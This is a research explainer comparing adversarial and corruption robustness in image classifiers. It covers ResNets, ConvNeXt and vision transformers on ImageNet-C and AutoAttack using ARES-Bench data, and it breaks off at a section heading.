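# Whether Large Data, Pretraining and Vision Transformers Remove the Tradeoff Between Adversarial and Corruption Robustness

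## What the tradeoff is and how it is measured

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "red fox" or "truck". Modern classifiers do this well on pictures that resemble their training data and much less well on pictures that differ from it. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to withstand deliberate changes to the pixels that are meant to cause a wrong answer but are too small for a person to notice. Corruption robustness is its ability to cope with pictures degraded by fog, blur, noise or heavy compression.

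The main method for gaining adversarial robustness is adversarial training, which replaces ordinary training images with versions altered to mislead the network as much as possible. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) gives typical figures for CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered accuracy on unmodified test images from 95.2% to 87.3%. It can also lower accuracy on corrupted images. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) surveyed the literature and found that most earlier work took adversarial training to harm accuracy on corrupted images, or at best to leave it unchanged. This loss of accuracy on corrupted images is the tradeoff between adversarial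 and corruption robustness. Whether it shrinks with larger networks, more data, newer architectures and pretraining (training first on a large dataset, then adjusting the network to the target task) depends partly on what one measures.

### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image that looks unchanged to a person but that the network gets wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the defence against such images the form that most later work uses:

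$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image from the data distribution $D$, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The perturbation $\delta$ is a small change to the pixels. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that change. Standard training leaves out the inner maximum and minimises the average loss on unperturbed images.

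The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change an attacker may make to an image, as measured by a norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the usual choice, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255, common on the large ImageNet dataset, lets every value change by up to four steps. The ℓ2 norm limits the overall length of the change, so an attacker may alter a few pixels strongly or many pixels slightly.

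Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point close to the original image. In each round, it computes which way to change each pixel to raise the loss and moves every pixel a fixed step in that direction. It then moves any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge. Several rounds produce a strong adversarial example, which the trainer uses in place of the original image to update the weights. For CIFAR-10, the team used seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

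If the loss is small for every allowed perturbation, no attack within the budget can succeed. This guarantee does not cover larger perturbations. Fog or blur changes many pixels by far more than 4/255, and Kireev and colleagues note that common corruptions are very far from the clean image in these norms. The objective does not include these corruptions.

### Robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Evaluators cannot try every perturbation, so they run attacks and count the images the network still classifies correctly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that this gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might cause more errors.

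PGD is often too weak to measure adversarial robustness reliably. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced its failures to its fixed step size, which needs tuning and suits some networks better than others, and to the usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant can therefore make it look robust without changing any of its answers.

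Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with the same settings for every network. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's output scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and only the output scores, so useless gradients do not affect it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

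Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published defences that involve no randomness and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. One 2019 defence had a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%. In the re-test, it classified 69.6% of images correctly under self-adjusting PGD with cross-entropy, 29.7% under the same attack with the new loss, and 26.9% under all four AutoAttack attacks combined. Smaller gaps still appear in recent work. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% for one CIFAR-10 network under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% for the same training method under AutoAttack. Comparing one model's PGD result with another's AutoAttack result can therefore create or hide a difference of about nine points.

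Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard on AutoAttack. They also invite outside researchers to submit attacks designed for a particular defence, in case new defences overfit to the standard attacks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool. Lorenz and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, showed that simple detectors catch nearly all of its perturbations at 8/255, and that it becomes less effective as image resolution rises. These objections concern how realistic the attack is, so they matter less when comparing two training methods on the same images at the same budget, as this report does, though they are a reason not to compare robust accuracies across datasets. AutoAttack is also of little use for comparing networks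 without robust training, because nearly all of them score below 10% under it (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2025).

### Corruption accuracy and mCE

The standard test of corruption robustness is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made by altering the validation images of ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 categories. It has 15 types of corruption in four groups:

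- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type comes at five severities, for 75 corrupted copies of the validation set. The same paper introduces CIFAR-10-C, built the same way from CIFAR-10. It asks researchers not to train on these corruptions, since the aim is to test how networks handle damage they have not seen. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, a corruption does not depend on the network under test. The score is an average over corruptions, whereas robust accuracy is a worst case.

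On CIFAR-10-C most researchers report corruption accuracy, the plain average over all types and severities. On ImageNet-C many report the mean corruption error, or mCE, which adjusts for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. Let $E_{c,s}$ be the network's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, write the measure in a form equivalent to this:

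$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{c,s}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \frac{\mathrm{CE}_c}{\mathrm{CE}_c^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

AlexNet, a network from 2012, is the baseline and scores 100% by definition. Lower scores are better. A calculation with two corruptions and invented error rates shows how the measure works.

| Corruption | Errors at severities 1 to 5 (%) | Mean error (%) | AlexNet's mean error (%) | Ratio |
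|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 40 | 80 | 0.50 |
| Brightness | 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 | 30 | 50 | 0.60 |

The mCE is the mean of the two ratios, 55%. The plain average error is 35%, so corruption accuracy is 65%. Liu and colleagues report 1 − mCE, which is not an accuracy. Here it would be 45%, 20 points below the corruption accuracy.

The choice of measure can even change the conclusion. Suppose another training method lowers the noise error by ten points and raises the brightness error by ten points. Corruption accuracy stays at 65%, but the ratios become 0.375 and 0.80, and the mCE rises to 58.75%. This happens because AlexNet makes fewer errors on brightness, so each error there counts for more. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) discusses a roughly similar shift under adversarial training,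 which helps with noise and many blurs but hurts with fog and contrast. Two papers can therefore report tradeoffs of different sizes from the same error rates.

### The network families

Three kinds of network recur in the evidence. Convolutional networks pass small learned filters across the image, so early layers respond to local patterns and later layers combine them. The usual reference model is ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and use self-attention, which lets every patch draw on information from every other patch. ConvNeXt is a modernised convolutional network that cuts the input into patches as transformers do, uses larger filters, and has fewer activation and normalisation layers. Comparisons with ConvNeXt help show whether a vision transformer's advantage comes from self-attention or from newer design in general.

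### Three questions behind one word

Researchers use "tradeoff" for answers to three different questions, and a good deal of apparent conflict in the literature comes from this.

The narrowest question is how much adversarial training reduces corruption robustness at a fixed architecture. The corruption gap measures this as the corruption score of a standard-trained model minus that of an adversarially trained model with the same architecture. A fair comparison also holds the data, augmentation and any pretraining equal, which is rare in published model collections.

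A broader question is whether corruption accuracy rises or falls as researchers build stronger robust models. Answering it means comparing robust models with one another, which doesn't require a standard-trained model. A hypothetical example shows how much the answers to the two questions can differ.

| Network | Corruption accuracy, standard training | Corruption accuracy, adversarial training | Corruption gap |
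|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Large | 65% | 55% | 10 points |

Adversarial training adds ten errors per hundred images at either network size, raising the number from 50 to 60 in the small network and from 35 to 45 in the large one. Robust models have improved by 15 points, and the large robust model now makes fewer errors than the small standard one, so comparing a new robust model with an old baseline can wrongly suggest that the tradeoff has gone. The tradeoff is arguably worse at the larger size, where adversarial training raises the number of errors by 29%, compared with 20% in the small network.

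The example is fairly realistic, because scale helps standard models too. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models on six families of altered images, including ImageNet-C, and measured how often an alteration turned a right answer into a wrong one. That rate fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size and by about 3 points for each tenfold increase in training data. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so the separate effects of size and data are uncertain, and the averages include alterations other than corruptions. Even so, standard models are improving, so a rising score for robust models is not by itself evidence that the gap is closing.

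Robust accuracy can also be measured on corrupted images. The evaluator first corrupts the image, for instance with fog, and then attacks the foggy image within the usual budget. The result can never exceed the network's ordinary corruption accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the image unchanged. Corruption accuracy and robust accuracy on clean images do not determine how much lower the result will be, because a network may do well on both and still fail on foggy images that have been attacked.

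### The share that belongs to clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, the accuracy on unmodified test images, and a network that misclassifies more clean images will generally misclassify more foggy ones. Part of any corruption gap therefore comes from lower clean accuracy. When Hendrycks and Dietterich compared standard architectures, mCE fell from 100% for AlexNet to 76.7% for ResNet-50, but they concluded that better clean accuracy explained most of the gain.

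A robust model's lower corruption accuracy can come from lower clean accuracy or from extra fragility under corruption, and the split between the two depends on how it is calculated. Suppose a standard model has 80% clean accuracy and 50% corruption accuracy, and a robust one has 70% and 42%. The standard model keeps five eighths of its clean accuracy under corruption. If the robust model kept the same share, it would score about 44%, so by this method roughly 6 points of the 8-point gap come from clean accuracy and 2 from extra fragility. Hendrycks and Dietterich's relative mCE uses subtraction instead. It measures how far the error rises between clean and corrupted images, relative to the same rise for AlexNet. The standard model's error rises by 30 points and the robust model's by 28, which makes the robust model look slightly less fragile. Both methods are reasonable, and whether adversarial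 training appears to harm corruption robustness beyond its effect on accuracy can depend on which one is used. The raw gap, with clean accuracy reported beside it, is safer to compare.

### Two expectations about scale

Whether scale should remove the tradeoff depends on what causes it. One explanation is too little data and too little capacity, the range of functions that a network can represent. Mądry and colleagues make the case for capacity. A classifier that must give the same answer throughout a small box around each image needs a more complicated boundary between classes than one that only has to classify the image itself correctly. When they trained very small networks against PGD, the networks lost accuracy on natural images or collapsed into predicting one fixed class. Wider networks reached a lower adversarial loss.

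Raghunathan and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that reached 100% accuracy on its training images, both clean and attacked, so they attributed its lower test accuracy to worse generalisation rather than limited capacity. To study why, they built a toy problem in which nearly all data points lie along a straight line, but small perturbations of a point must receive the same output as the point itself. The true function is therefore a staircase. With few examples, standard training fits a straight line and does well, while adversarial training fits steps around the available points and predicts poorly between them. With enough examples, the adversarially trained model catches up and ends with the lower error. On subsets of CIFAR-10, the clean-accuracy gap between the two kinds of training also narrowed as the number of images grew. The researchers extrapolated beyond the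 size of the full dataset to suggest that more data should close the gap. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) derives a similar effect in linear regression, but leaves open whether enough unlabelled data can remove the tradeoff completely. All of this evidence concerns clean accuracy, and applies to corruption robustness only to the extent that clean accuracy drives it.

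The rival account is that training against small-norm perturbations causes the loss, whatever the amount of data. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, treat the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy as a principle for designing defences. Raghunathan and colleagues object that the theoretical examples behind this view let a perturbation change the correct answer, whereas an imperceptible change to a photograph does not change what it shows. This is a good reply for clean accuracy but a weaker one for corruptions, since a network could satisfy both the clean and adversarial objectives perfectly and still misclassify foggy images.

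Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, offer a mechanism that more data would not cure. They study linear regression with core features, which determine the output, and spurious features, which merely correlate with the core ones. They prove that the adversarial loss equals

$$c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \left(c_1\,\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\right)^2$$

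where $\sigma_\theta$ is the typical size of the prediction error, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants, and $\|\theta\|_q$ measures the size of the weights in the norm dual to the attacker's. The attacker's budget thus acts as a penalty on large weights. Suppose that a core and a spurious feature are almost copies of each other. Putting weight 1 on the core feature gives an ℓ2 size of 1. Splitting it into two halves gives nearly the same predictions and a size of about 0.71, so under an ℓ2 attack the model gains by leaning on the spurious feature. Under an ℓ∞ attack the relevant size is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 either way, and the gain appears only if the spurious feature has the larger scale. This is a statement about the whole data distribution and not about a finite sample, so it would hold with unlimited data. When a new setting breaks the correlation, the model pays.

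The team then tested twenty adversarially trained image models on five benchmarks and found that they relied on backgrounds more than standard-trained models did, most strongly after ℓ2 training. This result concerns backgrounds rather than corruptions such as fog, and the main comparison averages over ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, so it gives no direct evidence about corruptions or very large networks.

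Kireev and colleagues complicate both accounts. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at several ℓ∞ budgets. Corruption accuracy was 74.5% with standard training, 82.7% with adversarial training at 1/255, and 73.8% at the usual 8/255. Adversarial training therefore did not in itself reduce corruption accuracy, and they attribute the decline at larger budgets to falling clean accuracy. The benefit almost vanished on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 of ImageNet's classes, where corruption accuracy was 47.5% with standard training, 47.7% with the best ℓ∞ budget and 48.4% with the best ℓ2 budget. A corruption gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the budget and the dataset.

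If data and capacity are the cause, the corruption gap at a given budget should shrink towards zero as networks and datasets grow. If the small-norm objective is the cause, robust models should improve with scale, but the gap should remain because standard models improve too. Rising corruption accuracy among robust models is consistent with both explanations, so comparing standard and robust models with the same architecture is a better test. More data might also close only the part of the gap that comes from clean accuracy.

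## Fifty-five ImageNet models compared architecture by architecture

Liu and colleagues built ARES-Bench, a benchmark of 55 ImageNet models. It includes fourteen networks with both a standard and an adversarially trained version, so the two kinds of training can be compared on the same architecture. Seven of these networks also have a version pretrained on a larger dataset. A fifteenth network, Swin-L, has a pretrained version and an adversarially trained version but no standard one.

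### How the benchmark pairs its models

Most of the standard models are public releases trained on ImageNet-1K, the usual version of ImageNet. The pretrained models, also public, were trained first on ImageNet-21K, which has 14 million images in about 21,000 classes, and then on ImageNet-1K.

Liu and colleagues did most of the adversarial training themselves, on four network families: ResNet, ConvNeXt, the plain vision transformer (ViT) and Swin. A Swin transformer computes attention inside small windows of the image and merges neighbouring patches in its deeper layers, which gives it some of the structure of a convolutional network. The team took robust models of a fifth family, XCiT, from the RobustBench leaderboard. XCiT computes attention across feature channels instead of patches. The letters S, M, B and L after a model's name stand for small, medium, base and large.

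Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every weight update needs extra passes through the network to compute the attack. To reduce this, the team used projected gradient descent with only three steps at a budget of 4/255. Each step was two thirds of the budget, so three steps were just enough to move a pixel from one edge of its allowed range to the other. The ConvNeXts and transformers trained for 300 epochs (full passes through the data) and the ResNets for 95. All of them trained with heavy augmentation, which included random colour changes, erased patches, RandAugment (random transformations such as shearing and contrast adjustment) and Mixup, which blends two images and their labels.

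The team measured clean accuracy and corruption scores on the full validation set but ran AutoAttack on only 1,000 random images. With that sample size, a robust accuracy of 60% is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, which is more than the gap between the best two networks.

### Six networks under three kinds of training

The table gives results for six of the networks, in per cent. The corruption score is 1 − mCE, so higher is better, and a dash marks a combination that ARES-Bench lacks. The table includes robust accuracy only for the adversarially trained models because nearly all the others fail under AutoAttack.

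| Network | Clean, standard | Clean, pretrained | Clean, adversarial | 1 − mCE, standard | 1 − mCE, pretrained | 1 − mCE, adversarial | AutoAttack, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 | – | 66.1 | 23.3 | – | 15.3 | 34.1 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3 | 86.6 | 78.1 | 55.4 | 63.7 | 40.7 | 60.1 |
| ViT-S | 74.4 | 81.4 | 70.2 | 32.0 | 47.1 | 27.8 | 43.7 |
| ViT-B | 75.8 | 84.6 | 73.4 | 34.3 | 57.5 | 36.6 | 49.7 |
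| Swin-B | 83.4 | 85.1 | 76.8 | 45.6 | 56.4 | 39.3 | 57.3 |
| Swin-L | – | 86.3 | 78.7 | – | 61.3 | 43.4 | 62.3 |

Adversarial training lowers ResNet-50's corruption score by 8.0 points, from 23.3 to 15.3. It lowers ConvNeXt-L's score by 14.7 points and Swin-B's by 6.3, but raises ViT-B's by 2.3.

The gaps are much larger when the baseline is the pretrained model: 23.0 points for ConvNeXt-L, 17.1 for Swin-B and 20.9 for ViT-B. These gaps combine the effects of pretraining and adversarial training. Pretraining alone raised ConvNeXt-L's standard score by 8.3 points, so only the remaining 14.7 can be due to adversarial training at equal data. The full 23.0-point gap is still relevant to someone choosing a model, because the pretrained ConvNeXt-L is freely available and they would be giving it up.

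The largest networks may need a different baseline. Liu and colleagues write that starting from ImageNet-21K weights let them train larger robust models without a huge amount of computation. If the robust ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L started from these weights, their proper baselines are the pretrained models, and the gaps are 23.0 and 17.9 points.

### Robust models improve with size, and the gap stays

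The next table lists the corruption scores of the adversarially trained models in order of size, along with their corruption gaps.

| Family | Sizes | 1 − mCE, adversarial | Gap to standard model | Gap to pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 50, 101, 152 | 15.3, 20.6, 24.4 | 8.0, 9.0, 6.3 | – |
| ConvNeXt | S, B, L | 36.5, 38.8, 40.7 | 14.0, 14.4, 14.7 | 19.8, 20.8, 23.0 |
| ViT | S, B | 27.8, 36.6 | 4.2, −2.3 | 19.3, 20.9 |
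| Swin | S, B, L | 37.1, 39.3, 43.4 | 8.0, 6.3, – | 13.5, 17.1, 17.9 |
| XCiT | S, M, L | 28.5, 30.2, 32.0 | 21.6, 20.3, 18.2 | – |

Within every family, larger robust models have higher corruption scores and higher accuracy under AutoAttack. The corruption score rises from 15.3 for the robust ResNet-50 to 43.4 for the robust Swin-L, and AutoAttack accuracy rises from 34.1% to 62.3%. The robust Swin-L also has a higher corruption score than the standard-trained Wide-ResNet-50, which scores 40.4.

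This progress comes more from newer designs and training recipes than from size. The robust ConvNeXt-S has 48 million parameters, compared with 57 million for the robust ResNet-152, and scores 12 points higher on corruptions. Going from ConvNeXt-S to ConvNeXt-L, which is about four times as large, adds only 4.2 points.

The gaps do not generally narrow as models grow. In the ConvNeXt family, the gap is nearly constant in points but grows in relative terms, with adversarial training raising mCE by 28% in ConvNeXt-S and 33% in ConvNeXt-L. Measured against pretrained models, the gap widens with size in all three families that have them. XCiT provides the strongest support for the view that scale helps. Its gap falls from 21.6 to 18.2 points as the network grows fourfold, because the robust models improve while the standard ones stay at about 50. Three models are too few to establish a trend,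 but if this one continued, closing the rest of the gap would take more than five further fourfold increases in size.

### How much of the gap follows clean accuracy

Every adversarially trained network in the fourteen pairs also lost clean accuracy, from 2.4 points for ViT-B to 11.4 for Wide-ResNet-50. Across the pairs, this loss correlates with the corruption gap at about 0.77. The correlation falls to about 0.57 without the two plain ViTs, so the loss of clean accuracy explains a good part, but far from all, of the differences between gaps.

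Multiplying a network's mCE by 0.81 gives its approximate error on ImageNet-C, because mCE expresses a network's errors relative to AlexNet's, and AlexNet's average error is about 81%, according to its scores in *Beyond Accuracy*. One point of mCE therefore corresponds to about 0.8 points of accuracy. Dividing the resulting corruption accuracy by clean accuracy gives the share of clean accuracy that a network keeps under corruption.

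| Network | Corruption accuracy, standard | Corruption accuracy, adversarial | Share kept, standard | Share kept, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 32% | 50% | 48% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 64% | 52% | 76% | 67% |
| ViT-S | 45% | 42% | 61% | 60% |
| ViT-B | 47% | 49% | 62% | 67% |
| Swin-B | 56% | 51% | 67% | 67% |

For ResNet-50, ViT-S and Swin-B, the standard and robust versions keep nearly the same share of their clean accuracy under corruption, so almost all of their corruption gap comes from the robust version's lower clean accuracy. But the robust ConvNeXt-L scored 52% under corruption, and it would have scored about 59% if it had kept 76% of its clean accuracy, as the standard version did. By this method, about 5 of the 12 points between the two versions come from lower clean accuracy and 7 from extra fragility under corruption. The subtraction method also shows extra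 fragility for ConvNeXt-L, whose accuracy drops by 20 points under corruption after standard training and by 26 after adversarial training. For ResNet-50 and Swin-B, it makes the robust model look slightly less fragile than the standard one.

The corruption gap is 14.4 points for ConvNeXt-B and 6.3 for Swin-B because the standard ConvNeXt-B scores much higher on corruptions than the standard Swin-B (53.2 against 45.6), at nearly equal clean accuracy. The robust versions have almost the same clean accuracy (77.1% and 76.8%) and corruption scores within half a point of each other. The larger gap therefore doesn't show that adversarial training harms ConvNeXt more than Swin, since a corruption gap depends on the standard model as much as on the robust one.

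### Unequal training recipes

This dependence matters because the standard models in ARES-Bench were released by different teams in different years. Liu and colleagues describe their adversarial training settings as similar to those of normal training, but the clean accuracies suggest that several baselines used older recipes. The standard ResNet-50 reaches 75.9%, while *Beyond Accuracy* reports 80% for the same architecture trained with A1, a later recipe with 600 epochs and stronger augmentation.

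The standard Wide-ResNet-50 reaches 81.5% clean accuracy and a corruption score of 40.4, well above the similarly sized ResNet-152 (78.2% and 30.7), probably because it was trained with a newer recipe. After adversarial training, Wide-ResNet-50 has a corruption score of 18.5, only 3.2 points more than the robust ResNet-50. The gap between its standard and robust versions is 21.9 points, nearly three times ResNet-50's. Most of that increase probably comes from the standard model's training, so it isn't good evidence that widening the network makes the tradeoff far worse.

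Corruption scores vary less among adversarially trained models, at least for ResNet-50. ARES-Bench includes three adversarially trained ResNet-50s, each from a different team. Their robust accuracy ranges from 30.9% to 36.9%, but their corruption scores are 14.9, 15.0 and 15.3.

Training recipes do affect robust models in other respects. Liu and colleagues trained Swin-S adversarially without any augmentation or regularisation and got 73.9% clean accuracy and 48.7% under AutoAttack. RandAugment added one point of robust accuracy and Mixup another 5.2. With label smoothing, which softens the training labels, and a running average of the weights, the network reached 76.6% clean and 55.6% robust accuracy. The results include no corruption scores, but a three-point rise in clean accuracy would probably carry over in part to corrupted images.

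The training recipes compared in ARES-Bench are only roughly equal, which probably understates the gap for the ResNets. The robust ResNets were trained with colour and contrast changes that resemble some of the ImageNet-C corruptions, while a standard ResNet-50 at 75.9% most likely had only simple cropping and flipping.

The comparison also doesn't control for the perturbation budget used in training. Another team trained one of the benchmark's robust ResNet-152 models at a larger budget, which Liu and colleagues give as 16/255 in one place and 8/255 in another, and added layers that filter noise from the network's internal features. This model scores 17.5 on corruptions, against 24.4 for the benchmark team's own ResNet-152 trained at 4/255, and its clean accuracy is seven points lower. The added layers and different training recipes may explain some of the gap, but its direction agrees with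 the CIFAR-10 results of Kireev and colleagues, in which corruption accuracy fell at larger budgets.

### The ViT-B exception

Liu and colleagues noticed that ViT was the only family in which adversarial training did not lower robustness to natural changes in the images. They conjecture that adversarial examples act as data augmentation and make up for ViT's weak inductive bias, meaning that its design builds in few assumptions about the data. A convolutional network applies the same small filter everywhere, so its design assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A plain ViT must learn such regularities from its training images, so it overfits more easily when images are scarce. Extra variation in the training data should therefore help it more than it would help a convolutional network.

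The exception is narrower for corruptions than described above, because only ViT-B improves on ImageNet-C after adversarial training. Liu and colleagues measure natural robustness as an average over ten test sets, including ImageNet-C. For ViT-S, adversarial training raises this average from 34.0 to 35.2 but lowers the ImageNet-C score from 32.0 to 27.8.

ViT-B also has a weak baseline. The standard version has 75.8% clean accuracy, about the same as a ResNet-50, which has less than a third as many parameters, and 7.6 points lower than a Swin-B of equal size. The standard ViT-L has several times as many parameters as ViT-B but scores only 75.2%, so the standard ViTs are probably overfitting.

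If overfitting is the problem, other cures for it should help at least as much as adversarial training, and they help far more. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K raises ViT-B's clean accuracy to 84.6% and its corruption score from 34.3 to 57.5, whereas adversarial training raised the corruption score only to 36.6. ViT-B also improves without extra images when it is first trained by masked autoencoding (MAE), in which the network learns to reconstruct hidden patches of an image without using labels. The MAE version in ARES-Bench, which *Beyond Accuracy* lists as using only ImageNet-1K, reaches 83.6% clean accuracy and a corruption score of 49.4. The adversarially trained ViT-B's corruption score is 12.8 points lower, a gap close to ConvNeXt's.

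This is compatible with the augmentation conjecture, because adversarial examples should help a network that lacks variety in its training data. But it also means that ViT-B's gain reflects a poor starting point and is weak evidence that transformers escape the tradeoff. The benchmark also can't show that the adversarial examples caused the gain, since the same recipe included RandAugment, Mixup and random erasing. Isolating their effect would require a ViT-B trained identically but without the attack, which ARES-Bench doesn't include.

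The earlier benchmark *RobustART* (2021) trained different architectures under aligned settings and also found that adversarial training helped transformers against every type of noise. Liu and colleagues object that these settings left its models performing well below the best available. If so, its transformers may have had weak baselines as well, and the agreement between the two benchmarks is weaker evidence than it seems.

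The robust ViT-B in ARES-Bench could also be improved. *Beyond Accuracy* tested another team's adversarially trained ViT-B, which has 77% clean accuracy and keeps 69% of it on corrupted images. Its corruption accuracy is therefore about 53%, four points above the rough estimate for the ARES-Bench model. By the same conversion, the MAE version scores about 59%, so a better adversarial training recipe narrows the gap to roughly six points.

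### The argument for an inherent tradeoff

Liu and colleagues conclude that, within any one architecture, increasing adversarial robustness reduces robustness to natural changes, and they call this tradeoff "inherent". They accept that adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape and less on texture, which their measurements of image frequencies also support, but they find that the resulting features transfer poorly to many real changes in images. They therefore reject the expectation, encouraged by earlier studies, that this shift would make networks more robust in general.

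Adversarial training hurts ConvNeXt-L on some of the other test sets and helps it on others. It lowers accuracy from 41.3% to 14.1% on ImageNet-A, a collection of unmodified photographs that are hard for ResNet-50 to classify, and from 27.1% to 17.7% on photographs with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. But it raises accuracy from 53.5% to 59.4% on ImageNet-R, which contains art and cartoons, and from 40.1% to 45.1% on black-and-white sketches. The paper's conclusion lists style transfer among the changes that robust features handle badly. But on Stylized-ImageNet, which repaints photographs in the style of other images, every network that the team trained adversarially beats its standard-trained counterpart.

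The accuracy that adversarially trained models lose relative to standard models on ImageNet-C also depends on how severe the corruption is. Their accuracy levels off at high severities, while that of standard models keeps falling. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the robust models' reliance on shape, since severe corruption destroys texture but leaves outlines more intact. Because mCE averages over all five severities, it doesn't show that the robust models' disadvantage is smallest at the highest severities.

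Thirteen of the fourteen matched pairs have a positive corruption gap, and the exception has a weak baseline. This is good evidence that adversarial training at 4/255, with the recipes of the time, lowered corruption scores in most architectures, including networks with nearly 200 million parameters. It doesn't show that the loss is "inherent", meaning that no change of method could remove it, because the table covers only finished models at essentially one perturbation budget. The comparison also contains no pair in which both networks clearly had the same pretraining. Liu and colleagues tested pretrained starting weights for adversarial training, but reported only clean and robust accuracy. We therefore can't tell from this evidence whether pretraining helps both networks equally, which would leave the gap in place.

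### What a later re-evaluation found

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes two robust networks from ARES-Bench, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, among its four main test models and lists the same accuracies under attack as ARES-Bench, 60.1% and 62.3%. *Beyond Accuracy*, which ran 326 models through the same set of tests, provides the most useful check on the ARES-Bench networks' corruption scores. It reports that the ARES-Bench Swin-B keeps 65% of its clean accuracy under corruption and ConvNeXt-B keeps 64%. This implies corruption accuracies of about 50% and 49%, within about a point of the values converted from mCE.

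The same study compared eleven adversarially trained models, including some from ARES-Bench, with standard-trained models of the same architectures. Average clean accuracy was 82% for the standard models and 74% for the robust ones. Under corruption, the standard models kept an average of 66% of their clean accuracy and the robust models 62%. Multiplying these averages gives corruption accuracies of roughly 54% and 46%. If the robust models had also kept 66%, they would have scored about 49%, so about 5 points of the 8-point gap come from their lower clean accuracy and 3 from losing a larger share of it under corruption. Measured in points lost instead, the robust models are no more fragile, since both groups lose about 28 points between clean and corrupted images.

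The difference between 66% and 62% was not statistically significant, even at the study's loosest threshold of 0.2. With eleven pairs from very different architectures, the test would easily miss a four-point difference, so the result is weak evidence against extra fragility. It has no bearing on the loss in raw corruption accuracy, because the measure divides out clean accuracy.

*Beyond Accuracy* also tried to reproduce the relationship between adversarial and corruption robustness in a pool of models similar to that of Liu and colleagues. It found a positive correlation of 0.65 and describes this as a successful replication of their finding for a given architecture. But Liu and colleagues concluded that there is a tradeoff for a given architecture. In *Beyond Accuracy*'s full set of 326 models, the correlation disappeared (p = 0.84).

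The null result for the full set deserves little weight because some of the corruption scores are hard to believe. ResNet-50 with the A1 recipe has 80% clean accuracy but reportedly keeps only 5% of it under corruption, while AlexNet keeps 34%. Dozens of models with related recipes have similarly low values. A fault in the evaluation seems more likely than a real drop this large, and such a fault would distort any correlation across the whole set. The averages for the eleven adversarial pairs look normal.

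The positive correlation in the smaller pool is easier to reconcile with a tradeoff because it comes from comparing different networks, and better architectures tend to do better on both measures. The robust models in ARES-Bench follow the same pattern, with ResNet-50 lowest and Swin-L highest on both corruptions and AutoAttack. When the architecture stays fixed and only the training changes, robust accuracy rises sharply and the corruption score usually falls.

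## Adversarial training with giant transformers and web-scale data

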